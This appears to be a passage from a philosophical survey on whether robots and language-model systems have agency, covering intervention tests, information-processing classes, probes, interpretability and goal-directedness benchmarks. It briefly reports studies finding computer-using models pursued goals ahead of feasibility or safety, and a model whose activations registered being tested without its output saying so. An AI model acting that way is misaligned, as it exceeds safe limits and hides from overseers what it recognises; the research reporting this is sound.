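Suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead. A mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. The experimenters could also leave the cheese on the right but change the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four. The mouse should again choose left, even though this means setting off away from the cheese. A mouse that habitually runs to the right, or even towards the smell of cheese, would fail this test.

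The experimenters can also test whether the mouse wants to be on the right-hand square for its own sake or only as a way of getting cheese. They could give it cheese at random, wherever it ended up. The mouse would then stop adjusting to changes in the ice if it had cared about its position only because of the cheese, but would keep adjusting if it wanted to be on the square for its own sake. Maximum entropy goal-directedness could not settle this question, and the experiment makes progress on it by breaking the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese.

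The mouse needs a chance to find out about each change, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish between changing the ice for a single trial and changing it for a long series, during which the mouse can learn. They prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and their goals, but only under strong assumptions, such as that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change. Real animals and robots don't, so a failure to adapt may reflect slow learning rather than a lack of agency.

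Under the definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a program by trial and reward as an agent, but generally not the program once it has stopped learning. Butlin would still count such a program as an agent.

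### Do interventions escape the objections?

Intervening works well for the maze and the stone, because the hungry mouse changes its route when an experimenter moves the cheese, while the stone stays where it is. It also excludes behaviour that achieves something by accident. Kenton and colleagues criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues for failing to do this, since it considers only what the system actually does. They add that a single choice between two options is already too short to describe more briefly by naming a goal. Even that choice can change if its consequences change.

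The result still depends on how the investigator describes the situation. If the investigator leaves the cheese out of the causal model, the procedure will identify position as what the mouse wants. The investigator must also decide what counts as an event, such as where the mouse goes, and what counts as a mechanism, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that the same causal model can be drawn with or without separate mechanisms, and that the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. They also prefer to measure agency by degree rather than give a yes-or-no answer, and describe the procedure as theoretical rather than readily usable. But they concede that the procedure has an advantage over their own measure, which may change greatly when a system moves to unfamiliar surroundings.

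The procedure can also fail when there is more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a person and a robot that share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is, and the robot has to learn it by watching. The procedure wrongly treats their decisions as those of a single agent. This is a serious limitation for social robots, because engineers often design them to help people with goals they already have.

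A weaker form of the triviality result also holds. A programmer who knows which changes the experimenters plan to make can write a response to each of them, much as in Block's conversation machine. The experimenters can best guard against this by making many different changes that the programmer is unlikely to have foreseen. The list of prepared responses then has to grow with every test the robot passes, while the description "it is trying to bring her a glass of water" stays the same length.

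### Trying it on a social robot

Suppose a caregiver thinks that Pepper tells jokes because it wants to make people smile. To test this, an experimenter could ask volunteers to spend two weeks smiling at its jokes and looking bored when it sings, and the next two weeks doing the reverse. If Pepper wants people to smile, it should then gradually sing more and joke less. If it follows fixed scripts, it would keep telling jokes even though the volunteers looked bored. Volunteers would be better than residents because residents would change how they treated the robot as it changed, which would bring back the problem of the two mice.

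If Pepper started to sing, it might still be seeking smiles only because people who smile stay longer. To test this, the experimenter could tell the volunteers to stay for exactly ten minutes, whether or not they smiled. If Pepper kept switching to whatever made them smile, this would suggest that smiles themselves were its goal. If it stopped, the smiles were probably a way of keeping its audience.

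A Pepper that kept joking would be harder to interpret. Its camera might not detect smiles reliably, it might have only one song, or two weeks might be too short for it to learn. The experimenter would have to check each possibility separately. A person can also fail such a test and still be an agent, for example by telling the same jokes at every family dinner although nobody laughs.

The water-carrying robot would be a better subject, because it learns. Suppose the engineers start giving it points for visiting the laundry and none for delivering water. If its learning is still switched on, it will eventually go to the laundry instead of bringing the residents water. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, its goal was the points. Someone who had only watched it deliver water could not have distinguished this from a goal of bringing people water, because until then it had earned its points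 by doing so.

If the experimenter switches off the robot's learning, it will keep delivering water whether or not it gets points. It might even keep driving to the old kitchen after the kitchen has moved. But a robot that plans its route with a map could find the new kitchen without learning new habits, provided it could update the map. Switching off learning therefore doesn't always stop a robot from adapting, and the experimenter would have to test which changes it can still cope with.

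A robot might pass every test even if something else was doing the adapting. When a hidden operator controls the robot, as in some of the experiments with iCub, the operator can notice that people aren't laughing at the jokes and try something else. A manufacturer could read the complaints from the first bad week and send Pepper new scripts overnight. In both cases, the volunteers would see the robot change its behaviour just as an agent would. To find out where the change was made, someone would have to trace the robot's commands to their source.

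## Can looking inside a machine settle the matter?

Tracing a robot's commands would show whether a hidden operator or an overnight update was doing the adapting. It could also distinguish robots that behave alike for different reasons, as Block's conversation machine and a person would. Kagan and colleagues add that circumstances can hide an ability, as when the best player at a poker table loses because of bad cards. They also note that programs that act to keep many courses of action open can perform as well as programs that maximise reward, although something quite different drives them.

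### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it responds. They present this condition as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and they sort systems into three classes.

A Class I system has no memory and passes on its input, perhaps making it stronger or weaker:

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

Here I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output and ε(t) is random noise. The gain, α(t), may drift over time but never depends on the input. Without the noise, anyone who knew the gain could work out the input from the output.

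A Class II system transforms its input in a way that nobody could reverse, and it can remember earlier inputs. But it always follows the same rule, T:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In a Class III system, the rule itself changes, and G describes how each output alters it:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Kagan and colleagues put simple reflexes in Class I and networks of living nerve cells in Class III, the only class that could include agents.

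They simulated one device from each class. The Class I device was a "thermostatic switch" that multiplied its input by one of two fixed numbers. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. The Class III device was a memristor modified so that its recent average activity slowly adjusted the strength and baseline of its input, much as sensory receptors adapt.

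They fed each device a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The switch produced two straight lines. The plain memristor retraced the same loop, a sign of memory, while the modified one's loop gradually drifted. In another test, the delay between input and output was zero for the switch, small and constant for the plain memristor, and steadily growing for the modified one.

All these tests compare inputs with outputs, so someone could run them without opening the device. Kagan and colleagues want to judge systems by their mechanisms instead of their behaviour, but a programmer who knew the test signal could write a fixed program that produced the same drifting loop.

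### Which class is a thermostat in?

Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. Engineers call a controller bang-bang if it switches abruptly between two settings, so an ordinary on/off thermostat is a bang-bang thermostat.

By Kagan and colleagues' definitions, a thermostat belongs in Class II. Suppose it turns on the heating below 20 degrees. Someone who knows only that the heating is on can't tell whether the room is at 19 degrees or 5, so nobody could reverse the transformation. Kagan and colleagues include applying a threshold among the things that T can do. Their simulated switch fits Class I only because a clock flips it whatever the input, which makes it like a heater on a timer rather than a thermostat.

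They may have had a real difference in mind. Some thermostats turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees the heating could be on or off, depending on what happened earlier. Such a thermostat has a memory, unlike one with a single threshold. But the simpler device still wouldn't belong in Class I, because its output doesn't reveal the temperature either.

The error barely affects their main claim, since neither class can include agents. The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more.

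### A changed state or a changed rule?

A memristor turns a voltage, V, into a current, V/r, where r is its resistance. Since r changes as current flows, the rule for turning voltage into current seems to change too. Kagan and colleagues answer that the rule is fixed, because the equations keep the same form and constants while only the memristor's internal state changes.

The equations that adjust the strength and baseline of their Class III device also have a fixed form and fixed constants. If we count the strength and baseline as part of the device's state, the device follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II.

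We can also move the plain memristor up one class. In the simulation, the change in its resistance depends only on its present resistance and the current through it. The current is the memristor's output, and the resistance determines how the memristor responds to the next voltage. Each output therefore helps set the next rule, as the equation T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) requires.

Suppose Pepper sets the volume of its voice by multiplying the noise level in the room by a stored number, and reduces that number by a tenth whenever it has spoken too loudly. Two engineers could describe this same program differently. One could say that Pepper changes its rule for choosing a volume, and the other that Pepper has a fixed rule, which includes the instruction to reduce the number.

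Floridi and Sanders could accept this result, because they make agency depend on the chosen level of description. It is a problem for Kagan and colleagues, who want agency to be an objective feature of a system. They could look for a distinction between rules and states in the system itself, for example that rules change more slowly, but speed is a matter of degree. They could instead use the fact that an artificial neural network stores its weights, the strengths of its connections, separately from its passing activity. But they put recurrent neural networks in Class III, and a trained one can keep its weights fixed while only its activity changes.

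An investigator can still ask whether the results of a robot's actions alter its later responses, and through which part. That question has a definite answer, but showing that the results do alter later responses would not establish much, since a single modified electronic component also meets this condition. Not every account of agency requires it, either, since Butlin would still count the water-carrying robot as an agent after engineers had switched off its learning.

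### Reading internal states as beliefs

Another way to inspect a machine is to ask whether the changes inside it make sense as reasoning. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo assume that an investigator knows all of a machine's internal states and how each input changes them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone must choose actions to earn rewards without seeing the true state of the world.

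The investigator proposes an interpretation that matches each internal state, m, with a belief, meaning a probability for each way the world might be. Beliefs have to change correctly. If input i moves the machine from m to m′, Bayes' rule must give the new probability of each possible state of the world, h:

P(h | m′) = P(h and i | m) / P(i | m)

The machine's output must also be the best action, given its supposed belief and goal.

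Suppose a robot has a thirst sensor and a counter that starts at 0. The counter goes up by 1 when the sensor reports "yes" and down by 1 when it reports "no". The robot offers a resident water whenever the counter is above 0. For simplicity, suppose her thirst doesn't change.

We could interpret the robot as believing that the sensor is right 80% of the time and that she is initially as likely to be thirsty as not. After one "yes", the probability that she is thirsty should be

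(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After a second "yes", the probability should be about 0.94. A "yes" followed by a "no" should bring it back to 0.5, and the counter does return to 0. In general, a count of n stands for a probability of 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ).

Suppose that, under the robot's goal, offering water to a thirsty person is worth 1 point and bothering someone who isn't thirsty is worth −2. At a count of 0, an offer is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points on average, so it is better to wait. At a count of 1, an offer is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, so it is better to offer. The robot waits at 0 and offers at 1, so the interpretation passes both checks.

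Other interpretations also fit. We could say that the robot believes the sensor is right 90% of the time, so that one "yes" makes it 90% sure. Or we could say that it believes the sensor usually reports "yes" when she is *not* thirsty, and that its goal is to offer water to people who don't want any. The robot's states and actions would be the same in every case, so nothing inside it favours the helpful interpretation over the malicious one.

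Biehl and Virgo accept that the goal and the world the machine supposedly has beliefs about belong to the interpretation. That world need not exist, and the machine never receives the rewards. They propose using "agent" for the machine and the interpretation together.

An investigator first chooses the possible states of the world, the reliability of the sensor and the goal, and the mathematics then determines whether that interpretation fits. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor had already made this point about beliefs in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). If a "no" reset the robot's counter to 0, for instance, the 80% interpretation would fail, because "yes, yes, no" should leave the probability at 0.8. But an investigator could then assume instead that the sensor never reports "no" about a thirsty person and that people can become thirsty at any time. Under those assumptions,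 the robot's beliefs would again change correctly.

Facts from outside the robot could narrow the choice. If the sensor detects dry lips, and engineers adjusted the robot until residents were satisfied, the helpful interpretation is much more plausible. Biehl and Virgo leave out such facts to allow for agents with mistaken beliefs. Their test is also very strict in requiring exact Bayesian reasoning. People often reason less well than that, so a machine could fail the test and still be an agent.

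Even a thermostat can be interpreted in a similar way. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a different version of the claim. If a device can keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs are about what is possible, not how probable it is, and they may be trivial.

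Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device, although the patterns that allow the interpretation are real. Finding that a robot has states that work like beliefs would therefore not distinguish it from a thermostat. An investigator would have to show that the robot's beliefs were richer than a thermostat's, or that the robot used them in more ways.

### Training a classifier to recognise goals

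Researchers can train a computer to detect goal-directedness from examples, without first defining what a goal looks like inside a machine. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do this with sparse rewards, which a system can earn in only a few situations. A robot that gets points only for delivering a glass of water has to take more distant consequences into account than one that gets points at every step. Xu and Rivera train a classifier on policies from a more goal-directed source and a less goal-directed one. If the classifier estimates a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

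Most of Xu and Rivera's tests use only policies, but one uses the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text). They trained copies of the model further on mathematics problems. In "dense" training, they corrected a copy on every token (a word or part of a word). In "sparse" training, they corrected a copy on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text.

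They then trained a classifier on activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from the one-token and dense copies. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier rated the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token copies and then the dense ones. They report an accuracy of over 70% for dense training.

The classifier had learned to detect something about how the copies were trained, but this may have little to do with goals. One-token training does not reward a model for the distant results of its choices. It still corrects the model's prediction of the next token, only less often. Because the token is chosen at random, the corrections push the model in the same direction, on average, as dense training does. The classifier may have detected only how much correction each copy had received.

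Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way of checking which systems are goal-directed. They also report that classifiers that examined policies for driving a simulated taxi failed a test. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The classifiers seemed to be measuring how often the taxi stayed where it was.

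Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. A probe, a classifier that reads a network's internals, depends on the examples people give it. Without exact criteria for having a goal, nobody can properly check what the probe has learned. Suppose Butlin and Barandiaran each labelled a thousand machines as agents or non-agents and trained a probe on them. Each probe might match its labeller's judgement on 99% of new machines. The two probes could still classify the water-carrying robot differently, because Butlin and Barandiaran disagree about whether it is an agent.

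A goal may also take very different forms in different networks, so a probe that works on one could fail on another. And part of a goal may lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nobody could tell from its brain alone that it was looking for cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used probes to try to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals.

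That conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine how it sorts things, so someone could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both. The failure shows only that these probes could not extract the answer from the weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations. It is also doubtful that sorting is a goal. Butlin does not think AlexNet, which sorts pictures, is trying to achieve anything.

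### How much of a network can people read?

Researchers would depend less on such probes if they could follow a network's workings as easily as an engineer can follow Pepper's scripts. This was the long-term aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so people learn less from what they write.

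Researchers can already read some of what happens inside a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

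These descriptions have a further weakness as evidence of agency, because they come from a language model that learned words such as "believes" and "wants" from human writing. Describing a network as wanting something is therefore another attribution of agency, although it gives researchers a definite claim to test. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more modest tool that only identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

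Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after some ordinary improvements to the network's design. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work interesting but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to models whose designs are secret.

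Even if researchers knew what every neuron responded to, they would still have to find out how the neurons work together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two parts of a network can have a strong connection that seems to serve a purpose, even if they are never active together. Connections are especially important for finding goals, because a neuron that responds to glasses of water could help a robot fetch them, avoid them or merely describe them.

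A machine may also have no single part that represents its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and others, who found brain cells that tracked an animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself. Similarly, if the water-carrying robot stores its estimates of reward in a table, no single entry represents the goal of bringing people water. Someone who read every number would still have to work out where the robot would go.

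### What inspection can rule out

Inspection is most decisive when it shows that something is missing. Suppose engineers trace every joke Pepper tells to a fixed script and find that nothing a listener does can affect which joke comes next. Pepper is then not choosing its jokes to make people smile, even if people do smile. But to show that a connection is missing, the engineers have to check everywhere it could be. This is easy with a short script and very hard with a large neural network that nobody fully understands.

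Engineers can also find positive evidence. Suppose they identify a pattern of activity in the water-carrying robot that seems to represent where a resident is sitting. They change the pattern so it represents an empty chair, and the robot takes the water there. When they change it back, the robot returns to the resident. This result would be better evidence than a detour alone, because it would show which part of the robot was steering it and rule out many other explanations.

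This could be enough for someone who thinks agency is steering towards a result. Himma could accept every detail and still ask whether the robot was conscious, which the experiment did not test. Barandiaran and colleagues would still want to know whether the deliveries helped keep the robot itself going.

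## Do robots run by language models have agency of their own?

Engineers can trace every joke a scripted Pepper robot tells to a line somebody wrote. Many newer social robots instead use a language model to produce their lines during the conversation.

### How a language model runs a robot

*A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen, 2026) describes a program that lets a language model control a Pepper, the kind of robot Eriko talked to. The program sends a person's speech to the model, which runs on a company's servers and replies in speech. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that can give the robot a personality. During the conversation, it gets short messages about the robot, for example that someone has touched its right hand, that its charging flap is open or that a movement has failed.

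A text-based language model calculates the probability of each possible next word (or part of a word), given everything in its input. The software picks a word, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation. To move the robot Pepper, the model names a function from a list supplied by the programmers, and ordinary software carries it out. When someone asks what Pepper can see on the ceiling, the model works out the coordinates and calls a function that directs Pepper's gaze there. It then calls another function to take a photograph, and describes the result.

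Programmers still script much of what happens around the model. A separate part of the program tracks whether Pepper is listening, thinking or speaking, and mutes the microphone while the robot speaks. If something blocks the robot's path, the program automatically takes a photograph for the model to interpret. Researchers can also write a rule that makes the robot respond whenever someone comes close. A resident might think Pepper had decided to greet her, but the rule made it speak and the model generated only the words.

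According to Aronsson and Holm, the 2019 Pepper reacted only in preprogrammed ways. The 2026 version has much the same body, but it can answer unforeseen remarks and combine its functions in an order nobody programmed. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports that in 90 spoken trials, a care robot with a language model did the right thing 84 times, while a system that relied on keywords did so 44 times. Both handled explicit commands well, but when someone said "I'm thirsty", the language model inferred that it should fetch something, and the keyword system failed every time.

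Conversations do not change the language model's network. The classroom Pepper that Sievers (2025) describes in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* could refer to earlier remarks only because its program resent the entire dialogue to the model each time. The tutoring robot in *Building Knowledge from Interactions* (2025) keeps the last ten messages and a set of working notes. To carry anything from one conversation to the next, a program has to store it outside the network.

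Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, built such a store for Kim, a humanoid robot head. When someone speaks to Kim, the program gives each stored memory, m, a score:

R(m) = 50 × sim(m) + S(m)

Here sim(m) measures, from 0 to 1, how close the memory is in meaning to what the person said. S(m) is higher for memories that are recent, emotional or often used. The program adds the highest-scoring memories to the model's prompt.

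In an online study, 43 people watched videos of Kim with and without this memory. On a scale from 1 to 7, memory raised their average rating of Kim's sociability from 3.77 to 4.40, but its rated agency hardly changed (4.25 and 4.36). Aronsson and Holm require an inherent agent to relate to its past as its own. With its memory switched on, Kim seemed to do this when it suggested ramen to one person and added, "You mentioned it's your go-to comfort meal." But no such conversation had taken place. The person had mentioned it only in a questionnaire, and the researchers had copied the answer into the database.

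### Which part would be the agent?

The agent, if there is one, could be the network, the character it plays, the program that runs the network in a loop, or the whole robot.

The network contains everything the model learned in training, but by itself it only turns an input into probabilities. It does nothing until a program calls it, and the same network can run many robots at once. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find it hard to say what "the system" would be. The network is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

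The character depends largely on the prompt. Kim is ironic because its prompt describes it as an "ironic, friendly android robot head". In one part of its experiment, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) used a prompt that kept Pepper from referring to its appearance or to how it saw itself. Such prompts can change the character without changing the network. The character therefore looks like a role, much as Clark and Fischer's depiction account would suggest. But a role can still affect what happens, since a model playing a helpful assistant may call the function that fetches the water.

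If agency means steering towards a goal, the program that runs the loop is the best candidate, because the results of an action come back and affect the next one only in the loop. If Pepper fails to reach a resident, the program passes that result to the model, which can then try something else. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. The loop gives the model a record of earlier results, as the notes do for Leonard.

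The robot's body does not select its words. Studerus and colleagues' program also runs on an ordinary phone, which uses its own camera and only simulates the driving. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), the same conversational code ran on a Pepper robot and on an Echo Dot, a small smart speaker. But a smart speaker cannot carry a glass, so whatever brings water to a resident must include wheels and motors as well as the program.

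It is also unclear when one agent ends and another begins. Users of Studerus and colleagues' program can switch between models from four providers. Suppose a caregiver switches models but keeps the prompt and adds a store of memories like Kim's. Pepper then has the same name, manner and recollections, but a different network chooses what it does. Someone who identifies the agent with the network would call this a new agent, while someone who identifies it with the character might say that nothing important has changed.

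### Tools, agents and degrees

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, because an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation and a moment of conscious decision. AI systems get their goals from people, and any variation in their answers comes from randomness that developers built in. When a system does not serve its purpose, the manufacturer adjusts it as one would a tool.

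Rehak is right that randomness does not create agency, since rolling dice would not make a robot more of an agent. The argument about goals is weaker. A collie bred to herd sheep still pursues that goal itself, even if a trainer corrects it. Similarly, a waiter brings water because a customer asked for it, though he also has other aims, such as earning a living, that explain why he does what customers ask. Rehak could say that a language model has no comparable aims, but that would need evidence about the model and does not follow from where its instructions came from.

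Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different threshold for agency, one that requires neither life nor consciousness. On their account, an agent's actions must always depend on its history, its surroundings and a repertoire of abilities that it can extend, and must in turn change all three. The agent must also develop new goals while pursuing its original ones, as when a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone starts trying to crack open other things.

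Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, although some systems met some of the requirements. In a simulated town called Smallville, characters run by ChatGPT stored what happened to them and used it to make plans. When a character named Isabella invited others to a Valentine's party, some changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters could count as agents inside the simulation. Coscientist, a system that plans and carries out chemistry experiments, could act in the real world, but it started afresh after each experiment.

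They suggested combining the two designs, and some robots have since come closer to this. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a system that keeps dated notes and files of people's preferences and consults them when it decides what a robot should do, so its history affects its actions. To meet the whole standard, it would also have to extend its own repertoire and form new goals.

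Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, think we should study several dimensions of agency, each of which a machine can have to some degree, rather than set an all-or-nothing threshold. They say philosophers tend to take a normal adult as their model, conclude that machines are not agents, and then overlook what machines do in social life. For example, Google announced an AI system that could attend meetings on people's behalf. If everyone sent one, meetings would change completely, whether or not the system met a philosopher's definition of agency.

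Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) uses eight dimensions. On scales like these, a Pepper with a language model would rate well above a scripted one for generality. It might not rate much higher for its effect on the physical world, since it has the same arms and wheels.

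Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that there is a categorical difference between an agent and a system with some agent-like qualities. People rely on machines, but they trust agents and give them responsibilities, so they need to know which they are dealing with. This shows that a sharp line between the two would be convenient, but not that one exists. Parents decide how much to trust a growing child without waiting for a moment when the child becomes trustworthy.

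A scale does not settle whether a robot has inherent agency either. Wissuchek and Zschech deliberately grade systems by how they function and do not require mental representations. Searle could accept that a robot scores high on all eight dimensions and still say that it only behaves as if it wanted something.

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. They argue that a language model is not an individual, because people build and maintain it and nothing it writes helps keep it in existence. It has no norms of its own, because nothing is at stake for it and its standards of success came from outside. It is also mostly reactive, since it starts only when prompted. They concede that feeding the model's output back to it as input partly changes this, because the output then guides what it writes next. They call ChatGPT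 a "library-that-talks", whose answers have the structure of purposeful speech because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from.

A language model may have nothing at stake in keeping its robot charged. Suppose Pepper's prompt tells it to stay charged, and it drives to its charging station whenever its battery runs low. This would help to keep the robot running, but the network that chooses to recharge is on a company's servers and would be unaffected if the battery went flat. The body and the network together come closer to sustaining themselves, although they would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and the instruction to stay charged.

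Barandiaran and Almendros make too strong a claim for robots when they write that language models never "realize" a mistake unless something prompts them to. When the model runs in a loop, a failed movement can be that prompt, without anyone pointing out the error. People also often discover their mistakes by bumping into things.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

If a language model does badly at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

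GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured as carefully as it did there.

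Suppose two blocks chosen at random from four make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If a model's measuring skill should give it towers of 16.8 centimetres but it builds towers of 16.2, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring could score 1 with shorter towers, provided they were as tall as its measuring skill allowed.

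Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Most models scored below 1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

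The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. A low score could still mean that the model was pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage a model from measuring a block ten times.

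The score was not meant to distinguish agents from non-agents, and it would do so badly. A thermostat that does everything it can to keep a room warm would score 1, while a person bored by the blocks might score 0.3.

Later tests found models that pursued a task too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (October 2025) tested models that operate computers and measured how often they put a goal ahead of feasibility or safety. They did so in 80.8% of cases on average, from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to more than 84% for GPT-5 and several others. This is compatible with the earlier result, just as a builder can measure carelessly and also carry on with a job he ought to stop.

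Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes on a grid. It did worse in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. The researchers then took away the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

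The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including where the model was and where it was going, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is evidence against Rehak's claim that such systems have no internal representation of their situation. It does not show that the model intended to reach the goal, since a system can represent a place without aiming to go there.

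### Does a growing conversation change the rules?

Kagan and colleagues hold that only a system whose own activity changes how it responds can be an agent. A language model in use has fixed weights, W, and a context, C, which contains the prompt and the conversation so far. The probability of the next word, x, is

P(x | C, W)

Each word the model produces is added to C, while W stays the same. The rule therefore never changes if we define it as the whole calculation, but it changes with every sentence if we define it as how the model would answer the next question. Both descriptions are correct, as they were for the electronic components in Kagan and colleagues' simulations.

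Suppose a resident asks Pepper what she should drink, and it suggests coffee. She replies that coffee keeps her awake. When she asks again an hour later, it suggests tea. Pepper answers the same question differently because of what she told it after its first answer.

Asking how long such a change lasts and what caused it is more informative than asking whether it counts as a new rule. If the program keeps only the last ten messages, Pepper may be offering coffee again by dinner. If the program saves her remark to a file, the change could last even after the network is replaced. Either way, one conversation can affect another without any change to the network's weights.

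Butlin's account puts more emphasis on how the network learned. In the main stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. AlexNet, an image classifier that Butlin does not regard as an agent, was trained in a similar way. But developers then train the model further by reward, for example to give answers that people rate highly. Some also reward chains of reasoning that reach a good solution, so an early step can gain value from what it leads to. This is much closer to what Butlin requires.

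A robot could therefore inherit from its network some tendency to act for the sake of later results, though it is less clear what its goal would be. Nobody rewarded the network for relieving a resident's thirst. If training gave it any goal, the goal is more likely to be something like solving the problem it is given or producing an answer that people approve of, and bringing the resident water would be a means to that goal.

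### Models that have learned how agents talk

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a sign is weaker evidence when it exists because it resembles a human one. This mimicry argument applies strongly to language models. People often write about what they want, plan and regret, and a model that learned to continue such writing could produce "I'd like to help you" whether or not anything in it worked towards helping.

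What a model writes about its goal can also be a poor guide to how it acts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. We can't conclude from this that GPT-5.1 was hardly trying to win. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories in turns when they mentioned the objective, compared with 4.1 when they didn't. But Gemini mentioned it more often when it already held more territory, so doing well may have led to the mentions.

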